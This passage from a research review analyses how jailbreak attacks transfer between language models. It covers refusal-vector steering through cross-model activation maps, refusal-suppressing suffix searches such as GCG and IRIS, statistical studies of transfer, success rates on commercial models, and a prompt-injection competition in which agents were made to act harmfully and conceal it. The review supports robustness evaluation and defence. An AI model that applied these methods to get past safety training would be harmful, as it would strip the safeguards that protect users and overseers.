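*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test so far. It fitted maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its method, MATCHA, builds each layer of the second model from a weighted mixture of all layers of the first, whereas earlier methods usually matched each layer with one layer at a similar relative depth. MATCHA recomputes the weights for every prompt, then uses a small network shared by all layers to convert the mixture into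 the second model's coordinates.

They fitted the maps on about 1,000 ordinary instructions and tested them on 300 others. For each test prompt, they checked whether the predicted activations were closer to that prompt's true activations than to any other prompt's. MATCHA passed this test 81% to 85% of the time on average, depending on the relative size of the models, compared with 69% to 76% for matching by relative depth. Restricting the mixture to a single layer made the predictions much worse, so features that one model forms at one depth seem to be spread over several layers in another.

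For steering, they mapped the target's activations into the surrogate's space, added the surrogate's refusal vector there, and mapped the resulting change back. Both mappings can introduce errors. They measured attack success on three collections of harmful requests and treated the native vector as the upper bound. On average, MATCHA outperformed the five main alternatives on all three collections.

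The results for individual pairs are more mixed. In one breakdown, a plain neural network that converts all layers at once with no explicit matching had the highest success rate on 15 pairs, and MATCHA on only nine. MATCHA's success rate stayed below 19% on five pairs that combined Gemma with a Llama or Qwen model, and the plain network did better on all five. Yet the plain network was the worst of the tested variants at predicting activations. A map can evidently reproduce most of a model's activations well but distort the direction that matters for refusal, or do the opposite, so evaluators cannot infer one kind of accuracy from the other.

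The sign of the steering strength is another reason for caution. Sudakov and colleagues chose the strength for each pair on separate validation prompts, with negative values suppressing refusal. For six of the 42 pairs, all involving a small Qwen model, the best strength for MATCHA was positive, which should have made refusal more likely. Either the map had reversed the direction, or strong steering with either sign disrupted the model enough to stop it refusing. A successful attack is not good evidence in either case that the map preserved the intended meaning.

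### The access that a map requires

Steering vectors often work on an unrelated model after translation, but fail if copied unchanged. Translation does not give an outsider a new attack, however, because fitting a map between the models normally requires recordings of the target's activations or, in Lee and colleagues' method, the token vectors stored in its weights. Anyone with that access can compute the target's own refusal direction, so translation only reduces the number of labelled examples they need.

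Translating a direction from one model to another is most useful to researchers who have good examples for the first model and few for the second, the target. Bosco and Srinivasan used a translated direction to detect a kind of harmful prompt that was missing from the target's few labelled examples. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 74.2% of these prompts, compared with 62.8% for a direction computed on the target from those same examples.

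They also point out that the method could help someone remove the safety training from a model whose weights are already public. This counts as a white-box attack in this report, even though part of the calculation took place on another model.

### Text that imitates a steering vector

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, from November 2026, approaches the delivery problem from the other side by searching for text that has the effect of a steering vector. If $h(q)$ is the model's activation on a request $q$, the aim is a suffix $s$ for which

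$$h(q, s) \approx h(q) + \alpha v$$

Like any jailbreak suffix, the resulting suffix can be used without access to the target's activations. Its success rate is approximately capped by that of the steering vector. A suffix that imitated the vector perfectly would succeed exactly as often, and any additional success would have to come from something else in the text.

A steering vector or soft prompt adapted to work across models can lose effectiveness when it is imitated in text and again when that text is used on another model. In an invented example, a vector succeeds on 60% of requests to a surrogate, its imitation in text succeeds on 40%, and the same text succeeds on 10% of requests to the target. The success rate drops 20 points with imitation and 30 more with the move to another model. With only the 10% figure, a reader could not tell poor imitation from poor transfer. The 30-point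 drop is not a transfer gap, because calculating that gap would require a white-box success rate for the target.

As with image attacks, the two models do not need to share coordinates, and the attacker does not need a learned map between them. The text only has to move the target model's activations in a direction that means the same thing as the one in the source model. But a suffix fitted closely to one model's activations may rely on that model's peculiarities, as suffixes fitted to an exact target phrase do.

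## Statistical studies of which jailbreaks transfer

Most of the jailbreak experiments described so far used only a few models each, and their results conflict too often to show what makes an attack transfer. Two larger studies looked for measurable properties that predict transfer. One compared pairs of models, and the other compared the requests and suffixes that make up the attacks.

### Twenty models and 10,329 prompts

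*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 20 open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model can act as the surrogate for the other 19, which gives 380 ordered pairs. The prompts came from StrongREJECT, a public collection of 313 harmful requests, each rewritten in 33 ways, or 10,329 prompts in all. Some versions give the model a character to play, some encode the request in a simple cipher, and some add suffixes that other researchers had computed with GCG.

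Every model answered every prompt ten times, producing about two million replies. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. If the ten scores for a prompt are $J_1, \dots, J_{10}$, then

$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} J_j, \qquad \text{success} = \max_j J_j$$

A prompt that gets nine refusals and one reply with a score of 0.8 has a strength of 0.08 and a success score of 0.8. A prompt counted as working on the target if its success score was at least 0.5.

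Scores often varied widely between replies to the same prompt. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both the lowest and the highest possible. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said that ten replies per prompt were "nowhere near enough" because some harmful replies are rare.

This part of the study used ready-made prompts, so it has no white-box attack and therefore no transfer gap. "Transfer" here means only that a prompt which works on one model also works on another.

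### Similarity by nearest neighbours

To measure representation similarity, Angell and colleagues ran 10,000 harmless instructions through each model. They recorded the activations at the last token of each instruction, at a layer 80% of the way through the model. For every instruction, they then listed the 100 others with the closest activations in the same model. Write $G_A$ for the set of all links from an instruction to one of its neighbours in model $A$, and $G_B$ for the same set in model $B$. The similarity of the two models is the number of links they share divided by the number of links found in at least one of them:

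$$m(A,B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

A small example has four instructions, about bread, cake, taxes and visas, with only one neighbour listed for each. In model $A$, bread and cake are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are taxes and visas. Model $B$ has the same nearest neighbours, except that the one for visas is bread. If each instruction is linked to its nearest neighbour, the models share three of the five different links, so their similarity is 0.6.

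With 100 neighbours per instruction, a similarity of 0.5 means the two models' lists share about 67 neighbours on average. Two random lists of 100 would share about one, for a similarity of roughly 0.005.

Like CKA, this measure ignores rotations, which do not matter for a text jailbreak, and it can compare models with different numbers of activations. Angell and colleagues used harmless instructions so that the measure would not simply detect similar refusal behaviour. They chose the 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than if they had chosen the depth in advance.

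### Predicting success from strength on another model

For each pair, the study measured how well a prompt's strength on the surrogate predicted whether it would work on the target. It used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that works on the target was stronger on the surrogate than a randomly chosen prompt that fails. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

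For example, suppose four prompts have strengths of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the surrogate, and only the 0.9 and 0.3 prompts work on the target. There are four ways to pair a working prompt with a failing one, and the working prompt is stronger in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

The AUROC measures how well a prompt's strength on the surrogate predicts whether it works on the target. A high AUROC doesn't mean that the target is easy to attack. If only 50 of the 10,329 prompts work on the target, the AUROC is still 1 when those 50 are the strongest on the surrogate. According to Angell, the jailbreaks' success rates were fairly low.

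Pairs of highly similar models always had a high AUROC, meaning that a prompt's strength on one model was a good predictor of its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs had a low AUROC, but others had a high one. The high AUROCs among dissimilar pairs may arise because some prompts are strong on nearly every model and others are weak on nearly every model.

Angell acknowledged that the correlation was loose, and it is hard to separate from the models' origins. Pairs from the same family tended to have more similar activations, and such models often share training data or are trained on one another's outputs. They might share weaknesses for those reasons even if similar activations played no part. The same problem affects the soft prompts that Gupta and colleagues moved between fine-tuned copies of one model, because those copies had both similar activations and a common origin.

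Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the relationship looked stronger, and Angell and colleagues concluded that it strengthens with scale. The evidence for this trend is thin, because only six of the models were that large. The study averaged the two directions of transfer, which leaves 15 distinct pairs, and three of those consist of two releases of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

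A listener at the talk raised the more basic objection that a model would have nearly identical activations on harmless prompts just before and just after refusal training, but very different refusal behaviour. Angell replied that harmless prompts give a weaker measure of similarity, which makes any correlation more impressive, but conceded that someone could construct such a counterexample. All 20 models in the study had undergone safety training, so it could not have found one.

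The type of jailbreak also mattered. The published version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), reports that prompts asking the model to adopt a persona transferred far more often than ciphers. Angell and colleagues infer that persona prompts exploit representations that models share, while ciphers rely on quirks of particular models. Models' differing abilities could also explain the gap, since a cipher works only on a model that can decode the request well enough to answer it. In one example from the talk, a model misunderstood a garbled request and gave harmless advice.

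### Training a surrogate on the target's harmless answers

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues tried to make the surrogate more similar to the target. They had the target answer 52,000 harmless instructions and trained the surrogate to reproduce the answers, a procedure called distillation. They also trained it on 5,120 of its own refusals of harmful requests, because training on harmless answers alone destroyed its refusal behaviour. The training never used the target's replies to harmful requests.

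They did this for three pairs of models from different families and measured transfer in two ways. In one test, they took the ready-made jailbreaks whose strength on the surrogate exceeded a threshold and averaged their success scores on the target. In the other, they ran GCG on the surrogate before and after distillation and tried the resulting suffixes on the target. The table combines the paper's results with the relative gains Angell described in the talk. The range for the ready-made jailbreaks covers all thresholds and stages of training, so the gain at any one threshold can't be much larger than that range's width.

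| Surrogate | Target | Rise in similarity | Target scores, ready-made jailbreaks | Relative gain, new suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.10 to 0.12 | About 0.9 to 1.0 | Marginal |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.10 to 0.12 | About 0.55 to 0.75 | Almost 50% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | Gemma-2 27B | 0.14 (from 0.28 to 0.42) | About 0.5 to 0.8 | More than 50% |

The rise from 0.28 to 0.42 means that the two models shared about 59 of each instruction's 100 neighbours, up from about 44. Transfer improved for all three pairs at every threshold, but the large relative gains for new suffixes started from low rates. Even after distillation, new suffixes scored an average of only about 0.24 on Llama 3.1 and about 0.1 on Gemma 2.

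This is stronger evidence than the correlation because it compares each surrogate with its own earlier version. The target, the surrogate's original training and the harmful requests stay the same, so a common origin cannot explain the improvement. But the method requires many answers from the target, as does the image attack that trains a surrogate on the target's labels.

The rise for ready-made jailbreaks came from a change in which prompts passed the threshold on the surrogate. The prompts and the target stayed the same, so no prompt became more effective on the target. Suppose three prompts pass before distillation and score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on the target, for an average of 0.6. If distillation makes the surrogate resist the third prompt, the average of the other two is 0.85. Success on the surrogate is now a better predictor of success on the target. This is useful to an attacker, but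 it could also happen if the extra training made the surrogate more resistant in general, so that only prompts that are strong on most models still passed.

The new suffixes partly avoid this problem because they were different before and after distillation, but the analysis still kept only those that were strong enough on the surrogate. Distillation also teaches the surrogate to write like the target model, and the suffix search aimed for a harmful answer written by the distilled surrogate with its refusal direction removed. The experiments with shorter target phrases showed that the wording a search aims for can greatly affect transfer, so some of the gain may come from wording closer to the target model's.

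Distillation may also pass on refusal habits directly. Angell reported that one persona jailbreak had a strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen-2.5 7B before training but far less afterwards, because the model had begun to refuse it, like its teacher, Llama 3.1. None of the training examples contained that jailbreak. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) studies subliminal learning, a related effect in which a model trained on another's harmless outputs also picks up its unwanted traits. If weaknesses can pass between models in this way, greater similarity on harmless prompts may be a side effect of distillation rather than the reason attacks transfer better.

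Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off, but the transfer scores did not follow the same curve, so the timing does not settle whether similarity causes transfer. Angell and colleagues suggest that the curves differ because they measured similarity at only one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. A better test would train the same surrogate on answers from a third, unrelated model. If attacks on the original target improved just as much, similarity to that target could not be the cause. The 2025 version says that the induced similarity "causally" improves transfer, while the abstract of the published version says that increasing similarity "systematically" increases it, a weaker claim that fits the evidence better.

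### Ten thousand suffixes for each of four models

Ball and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) looked for properties of requests and suffixes that predict transfer. On each of four models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B), they ran GCG with 100 random seeds for each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They tried every suffix on the 99 requests it had not been optimized for, a total of 990,000 trials per model. Most of the study is therefore about transfer between requests on one model. A smaller test with Qwen and Llama 3.2 covers transfer between models.

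Some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A suffix could even fail on the request it was computed for and succeed on others. To explain these differences, Ball and colleagues measured three quantities at the end of the prompt, just before the model replies. Let $a$ be the model's activation for the request alone, $a'$ its activation with the suffix added, and $\hat r$ the refusal direction scaled to length one. Then

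$$\text{refusal alignment} = a \cdot \hat r, \qquad \text{suffix push} = a \cdot \hat r - a' \cdot \hat r$$

$$\text{orthogonal shift} = \big\lVert (a' - (a' \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r) - (a - (a \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r) \big\rVert$$

Refusal alignment (the paper's term is refusal connectivity) is how far the request alone moves the activation towards refusal. Suffix push is how much of this alignment the suffix removes, and orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions. For example, in two dimensions with $\hat r$ along the first axis, a suffix might move the activation from (6, 1) to (2, 4). The alignment is 6, the push is 4 and the orthogonal shift is 3.

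### What the regressions found

Ball and colleagues used logistic regression, which predicts the probability $p$ that a suffix works on a request:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,(\text{alignment}) + \beta_2\,(\text{push}) + \beta_3\,(\text{shift}) + \dots$$

The remaining terms are the interactions between the three quantities and a baseline for every request and suffix. Raising a quantity by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by $e^{\beta}$ when the other quantities are at their averages. The table shows the coefficients, and "n.s." marks those that are not statistically significant. The last column gives the share of the variation that the three quantities and their interactions explain.

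| Suffixes from | Tested on | Alignment | Push | Orthogonal shift | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same model | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% |
| Vicuna-13B | Same model | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B | Same model | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Same model | −0.18 (n.s.) | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-3B | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | −1.64 (n.s.) | −0.99 (n.s.) | 1.59 (n.s.) | 4% |

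Suffix push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where alignment mattered more. For a typical request and suffix on Qwen, one standard deviation more push multiplies the odds of success by about 21 and raises the predicted success rate from 3% to 39%. On Llama 2, it multiplies the odds by 37, but the success rate rises only from 0.06% to 2% because it starts so low.

Alignment and push are related because the alignment that remains after adding the suffix is the original alignment minus the push. If two requests receive the same push, the one that started closer to refusal ends closer to it. This may be why alignment predicted transfer only on Vicuna when tested alone, but was also significant on Qwen and Llama 2 once the regression included push. When tested alone, a larger orthogonal shift predicted more transfer on all four models. In the combined regression, however,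 its coefficient was negative on Vicuna and Llama 2, possibly because suffixes with a large push also tend to have a large orthogonal shift.

A suffix computed for one request is not much more likely to work on another about the same subject. Ball and colleagues measured how similar two requests were in meaning by the cosine between vectors representing them. Similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in transfer when the vectors came from the attacked model, and at most 0.6% when they came from a separate sentence model.

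Push explains much more partly because it is measured close to the outcome. Measuring it requires running the complete attack prompt through the model, and by the last token the activation may already reflect whether the model is about to refuse. The result is good evidence about how successful suffixes work but is less useful for predicting whether an untried suffix will succeed.

### Changing the requests and the suffix search

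Ball and colleagues also tested whether changing these quantities would change the success rate. They had Vicuna rephrase each request ten times and compared the change in alignment with the change in success. As expected, rephrasings that were less aligned with refusal were easier to attack, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Changes in alignment accounted for about 1% and 3% of the variation in success. The instructions also let Vicuna present requests as hypothetical, which could affect refusal in other ways.

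The other test added a term to the GCG loss that rewarded either push or orthogonal shift. On Llama 3.2, with 20 requests, the best setting for push raised the success rate from 1.38% to 2.14% of 40,000 trials. The best setting for orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%, a difference of 24 successes in only 2,000 trials. Each was the best of six settings, chosen using the same data that measured the improvement. The largest weights on the added term made the attack succeed less often than ordinary GCG.

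The result for push is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which removing or adding the refusal direction changed whether models refused. But Ball and colleagues ran this test only on Llama 3.2, so it does not show whether suffixes with more push transfer better between models.

### Pairs of models, requests and suffixes

The two accounts may describe parts of the same process. If two models represent text similarly, a suffix that moves one of them away from refusal may do the same to the other. Neither study tested this directly, because Angell and colleagues did not measure push and Ball and colleagues examined transfer between only two models. A direct test would measure the push of the same suffixes on many pairs of models and check whether it agrees more closely in more similar pairs.

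Similarity cannot explain why suffixes transfer better in one direction than the other, because $m(A,B)$ equals $m(B,A)$. Angell and colleagues also averaged the two directions of transfer. In the smaller test by Ball and colleagues, suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2, the harder model to attack, to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama 3.2. Qwen's suffixes succeeded so rarely on Llama 3.2 that the regression found no significant predictors. Suffixes from the harder model may produce more push, but the study did not test this.

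The studies also used different attacks. Ball and colleagues studied only GCG suffixes, which made up a small part of the StrongREJECT prompts. Angell thought interference with the refusal direction could explain GCG, but was unsure whether it also explained persona prompts, the most successful type in the larger study. Refusal alignment and push might therefore predict much less for other kinds of jailbreak.

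Both studies used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The largest model Ball and colleagues studied had 13 billion parameters, and two of their four models dated from 2023. Angell and colleagues included models with 70 billion parameters, but only from the Llama 3 series. Newer models differ in both size and refusal training, and Angell said in the talk that GCG no longer works well on most current models.

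Both studies also relied on automatic judges. Ball and colleagues checked theirs against human labels for 2,000 replies. Random judging errors would usually weaken the relationships the studies measured, but a judge that makes the same mistake on every model can create false ones. If it wrongly counts a certain kind of reply as a successful jailbreak, the prompts that produce such replies will appear both strong on the surrogate and successful on the target.

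Nearest-neighbour similarity requires activations from both models, and push requires the target's activations and refusal direction. An outsider attacking a closed model therefore cannot compute either measure, and neither can an evaluator choosing a proxy for such a model. The outsider could still train a surrogate on the closed model's harmless answers, but could not measure how similar the two models had become.

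## Attacks transferred to commercial systems

Only the company that runs a closed commercial model can compute a white-box attack on it. Outside researchers can measure $T$, how often a transferred attack succeeds, but not $W$, so they cannot calculate the transfer gap or the transfer ratio.

### What an outsider can measure

The outsider also sees only the system's replies. The company may place hidden instructions before the conversation, and it may run filters that block a prompt before the model reads it or a reply before the user sees it. Let $p$ be the share of attack prompts that reach the model, $c$ the share of those that the model answers, and $r$ the share of the answers that pass the output filter. The measured success rate is then

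$$T = p\,c\,r$$

With no output filter, a rate of 20% could come from a fully compliant model behind a strict input filter ($p = 0.2$, $c = 1$) or from a resistant model with no filter ($p = 1$, $c = 0.2$).

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, separated blocked prompts from model refusals on OpenAI's o1-mini. Of 2,500 attack prompts, 1,023 were stopped, probably by an input filter, 939 were refused by the model, and 538 succeeded. So 59.1% of the prompts reached the model and 36.4% of those succeeded, for an overall success rate of 21.5%. Without the filter, the overall rate would have been between 21.5% and 62.4%, depending on how many of the blocked prompts the model would have answered.

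Companies can also change the model, the instructions or the filters without announcing it, so two teams that test the same product a few months apart may be testing different systems. If a published attack stops working, the company may have fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked that attack, and outsiders usually can't return to the old version to find out which.

### Suppressing the refusal direction

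IRIS, an attack by Huang and colleagues, adds a term to the suffix search that penalizes activations along the surrogate's refusal direction. The search therefore favours suffixes that weaken refusal in general, which should transfer better if other models respond to them in a similar way.

The 2024 workshop version, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, reports that the new term raised the success rate on the surrogate, Llama 3, from 2% with GCG to over 56%. The 2025 version gives 58%. Ball and colleagues gained less than one percentage point from a similar change to GCG, but they used a smaller model and averaged over every pairing of suffix and request, whereas the 58% counts each suffix only on the request it was computed for. The suffixes computed on Llama 3 worked on 82% of requests to Vicuna and 8% of requests to Llama 2, so the rate on the surrogate poorly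 predicted the rate on either target.

Huang and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3 with a defence called circuit breakers, further training meant to cut off a harmful reply while the model is generating it. A single suffix or prompt from the ordinary Llama 3 succeeded on 25% of HarmBench requests. When 50 were tried on each request, at least one succeeded on 65% of them. White-box GCG had succeeded on only 2.5% in the defence's original evaluation. The measured transfer gap is therefore −22.5 points, which is another sign that the white-box search was weak. The target was a fine-tuned copy of the surrogate, which made transfer easier than it would be to an unrelated model.

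IRIS's results on commercial models depended on which search method it modified. With GCG, which produces meaningless strings, the best suffix succeeded on 22% of requests to GPT-4o. With AutoDAN, which alters a hand-written prompt, the success rate was 76%. The table shows the AutoDAN results with and without the refusal term. The first two columns of rates show how often each prompt worked on the request it was computed for, and the last two show how often the best of 50 prompts worked on 50 new requests.

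| Target | Own request, AutoDAN | Own request, with IRIS | Best prompt, AutoDAN | Best prompt, with IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2% | 56% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 14% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 46% | 60% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 54% | 56% | 76% |

On GPT-4o, the refusal term added 52 points when each prompt was tested on its own request, but only 20 when the attacker could pick the best prompt. Plain AutoDAN evidently produced many prompts that failed and a few that worked widely, and IRIS made good prompts much more common. Huang and colleagues define the best prompt separately for each pair of surrogate and target. If they followed that definition here, they chose it using GPT-4o's replies to earlier requests. The 54% success rate for prompts tested on their own requests would then be the better measure of pure transfer, and the 76% rate for the best prompt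 would partly result from querying the target.

The best prompts succeeded on 48% of requests to o1-preview, 54% to o1-mini and 66% to o3-mini, three models that reason at length before they answer. When a request counted as a success if any of 50 prompts worked, the rates were 82%, 88% and 78%. Each rate comes from only 50 requests. On HarmBench, a different collection of requests, the best prompt succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4o and 43% to o1-mini. With a different judge, those two rates were 44% and 36%.

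OpenAI has since replaced all the models these rates describe. The difference between the 58% on Llama 3 and the 76% on GPT-4o also doesn't measure a transfer gap, because neither figure is a white-box rate for GPT-4o and they come from different tests. The 58% is for GCG suffixes on the requests they were optimized for, and the 76% is for a selected AutoDAN prompt on new requests.

### Tests on newer commercial models

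Plain GCG suffixes have transferred poorly to newer systems. The 2023 suffixes worked on most requests to GPT-3.5, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (September 2026) still found a single-try success rate of 98.3% for GCG on that model. In the same test, GCG's rate was 12.7% on GPT-4o and 1.3% on Claude Sonnet 4. Its average over the six models tested, 43.3%, is unrepresentative because most of the successes were on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. *TAO-Attack* (2026), which improves on GCG, reached 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a suffix developed on Vicuna, but its rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models remained low.

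Other computed prompts succeeded more often. *JailBound* (2026) optimized prompts on the open model Qwen2.5-14B and tested them on nine commercial models. Averaged over two versions of the attack, the success rate was 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro. The version optimized more aggressively against Qwen succeeded less often on every commercial model. On Gemini 3 Pro, its success rate was 38.2%, compared with 56.8% for the other version. This looks like the overfitting that Zou and colleagues saw in 2023.

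Newer models were not always more resistant. These prompts succeeded more often on Gemini 3 Pro (47.5%) than on Gemini 2.5 Pro (36.2%). Jailbreak images were the least effective. The image in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* raised the success rate on GPT-5 only from 24% to 26%, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rate was lower with the image than with no attack.

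These studies mostly attack a model through its ordinary interface, and a product with several separate filters is harder to attack. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on a model behind layered safeguards. The attacks succeeded 71% of the time with query access to the target pipeline and 33% of the time when transferred from another pipeline.

### A competition between human attackers

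A much larger test of transfer used attacks written by people rather than by search programs. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in prompt injection, in which competitors attacked AI agents by hiding instructions in material such as emails, web pages and code. Over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded against every model at least once, according to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST.

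*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the 41 scenarios, which covered agents that call software tools, write code or operate a computer screen. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and show no sign of it in its final reply. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model scored the reply. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every exploratory try, so they are not comparable with the rates per request in the jailbreak studies.

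After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran each one once on the original models and two others. They skipped scenarios that require images for the four models that cannot process them. Success rates ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open model. These rates include attacks rerun on the model they had originally broken. About 67 of the 2,679 attacks succeeded on Opus. The full set included 44 that had originally broken Opus, and at least half of those worked again, so attacks from other models succeeded on Opus at most 1.7% of the time.

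| Attacks that had broken | Success rate on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% to 81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% on Claude Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

Attacks that worked on resistant models transferred well to weaker ones, but seldom the other way round. Computed suffixes showed a similar pattern when Llama 2 or Llama 3.2 was the surrogate. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome thorough safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions.

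Differences in scenario difficulty may explain part of the asymmetry. In the main rounds, competitors broke Opus in only 13 of 37 scenarios, and these were probably among the easiest. If so, the 44 attacks from Opus would have been more likely to succeed on every model, whatever their wording. Comparing attacks from different models within the same scenario would separate the strength of the attack from the ease of the task.

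Transfer is also harder to establish for human attacks than for computed ones. A suffix search has a known surrogate and a fixed number of steps, so a researcher can be sure that it didn't use the target. A competitor reads replies, revises the text and can switch between models. An attack recorded as a success on Opus may have begun on an easier model, in which case its later success on that easier model is hardly transfer. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this reuse may inflate their figures.

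People write attacks in ordinary language and reuse tricks they have seen work before. One competitor wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. GCG does not select for meaningful text, and its strings can depend on quirks of one model's training. These differences might explain why human attacks transfer better, but the competition did not include computed attacks on the same tasks, so its results can't confirm this.

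The conditions favoured the attackers, who saw the whole conversation before writing their attacks and knew which action to aim for. Gray Swan also asked companies to switch off any separate filters, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. The results therefore apply more to the models than to the products built on them. Rerunning each attack only once also gives a noisy measure, since many attacks failed the second time even on the model they had first worked against.

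Which of two models is more vulnerable can depend on the type of attack. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 16% of the rerun attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 45%, but in *JailBound* the newer model was more vulnerable. Resisting hidden instructions and refusing harmful requests are different skills, and a company may improve one without improving the other.

In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou reports that 15% to 50% of attacks in an earlier Gray Swan competition worked across different models. The newer contest is now held regularly, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026.

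### Developers' own comparisons

Developers could supply the missing white-box rates, and several have described what internal access adds. OpenAI trained a language model to find prompt injections against the browser agent in its Atlas product. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says this automated attacker had an "asymmetric advantage" over outsiders because it could read the agent's reasoning, which the company hides from users. The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. But it also had a lot of computing power and its own training, so access to the hidden reasoning may not be the main reason it succeeded.

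Anthropic gave government testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) versions of its models without safeguards, its filters' scores for each prompt, and internal documents. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) concludes that deeper access helped the testers find more sophisticated weaknesses. UK AISI also says that non-public tools and details of the safeguards helped its evaluations. Neither account gives success rates with and without the extra access or describes an attack computed from gradients.

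Google DeepMind had access to Gemini's gradients but chose not to rely on them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes four automated attacks, two using the probabilities Gemini assigned to possible outputs and two using only its final answers. In early trials, a search guided by output probabilities was more efficient than GCG at finding attacks that worked across conversations, so the team dropped GCG. Full access to the parameters may therefore help less with text attacks than with image attacks, at least with the search methods available in 2025. The team tested the model alone and noted that the additional safeguards in Google's products would change the attack success rates.

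OpenAI came closest to a paired test in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). It attacked its own o1-preview and o1-mini models with soft prompts computed from their parameters, which is a white-box attack, and also with human testers and an automated attacker that saw only the models' replies. OpenAI measured the effort behind the soft prompts in vectors and optimization steps but the automated attacker's effort in queries, so the two attacks can't be compared at equal effort. The attacks made without internal access were also mostly developed directly against the target instead of being computed on a surrogate, so even a complete set of success rates would not give a transfer gap.

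According to the developers' reports, access to the model helps attackers, as expected mathematically for the best possible attack, but the reports don't show how much it helps. A company could measure the advantage by running the same search on its own model and on a surrogate, then scoring both sets of attacks under the same conditions.

### Reading high and low transfer rates

A high success rate for a transferred attack is strong evidence that a system is vulnerable. It also limits how large the transfer gap can be, as it did for the altered photographs. If the true rate for GPT-4o is 76%, a perfect white-box attack could have scored at most 24 percentage points higher. This limit applies only to the version of the system in use on the day of the test.

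A transferred attack may have a high success rate because the surrogate and the target share a weakness, or mostly because of a hand-written starting prompt. Researchers can test the second explanation by sending the starting prompt without any optimization.

When a transferred attack has a low success rate, a better attack may still succeed more often. The surrogate may have been a poor match for the target, the search may have overfitted to the surrogate, or a filter may have recognized the text. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports that GCG suffixes succeeded on 1.3% of single tries on Claude Sonnet 4, while an attack it calls "Adaptive" reached 11.9% in one try and 44% with the maximum number of queries. Small samples add to the uncertainty. If an attack fails on all 50 requests in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%.

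Low success rates are useful for estimating the immediate risk from someone who copies a particular attack and sends it once. They are more informative when the same attack has succeeded on another model, because the failure then cannot be due to a broken attack. Each of the 2,679 attacks in the competition's rerun had already worked on at least one model, so Claude Opus 4.5's low rate is good evidence that it resists many attacks that defeat other models. However, people who kept trying had successfully attacked it in about a third of the scenarios.

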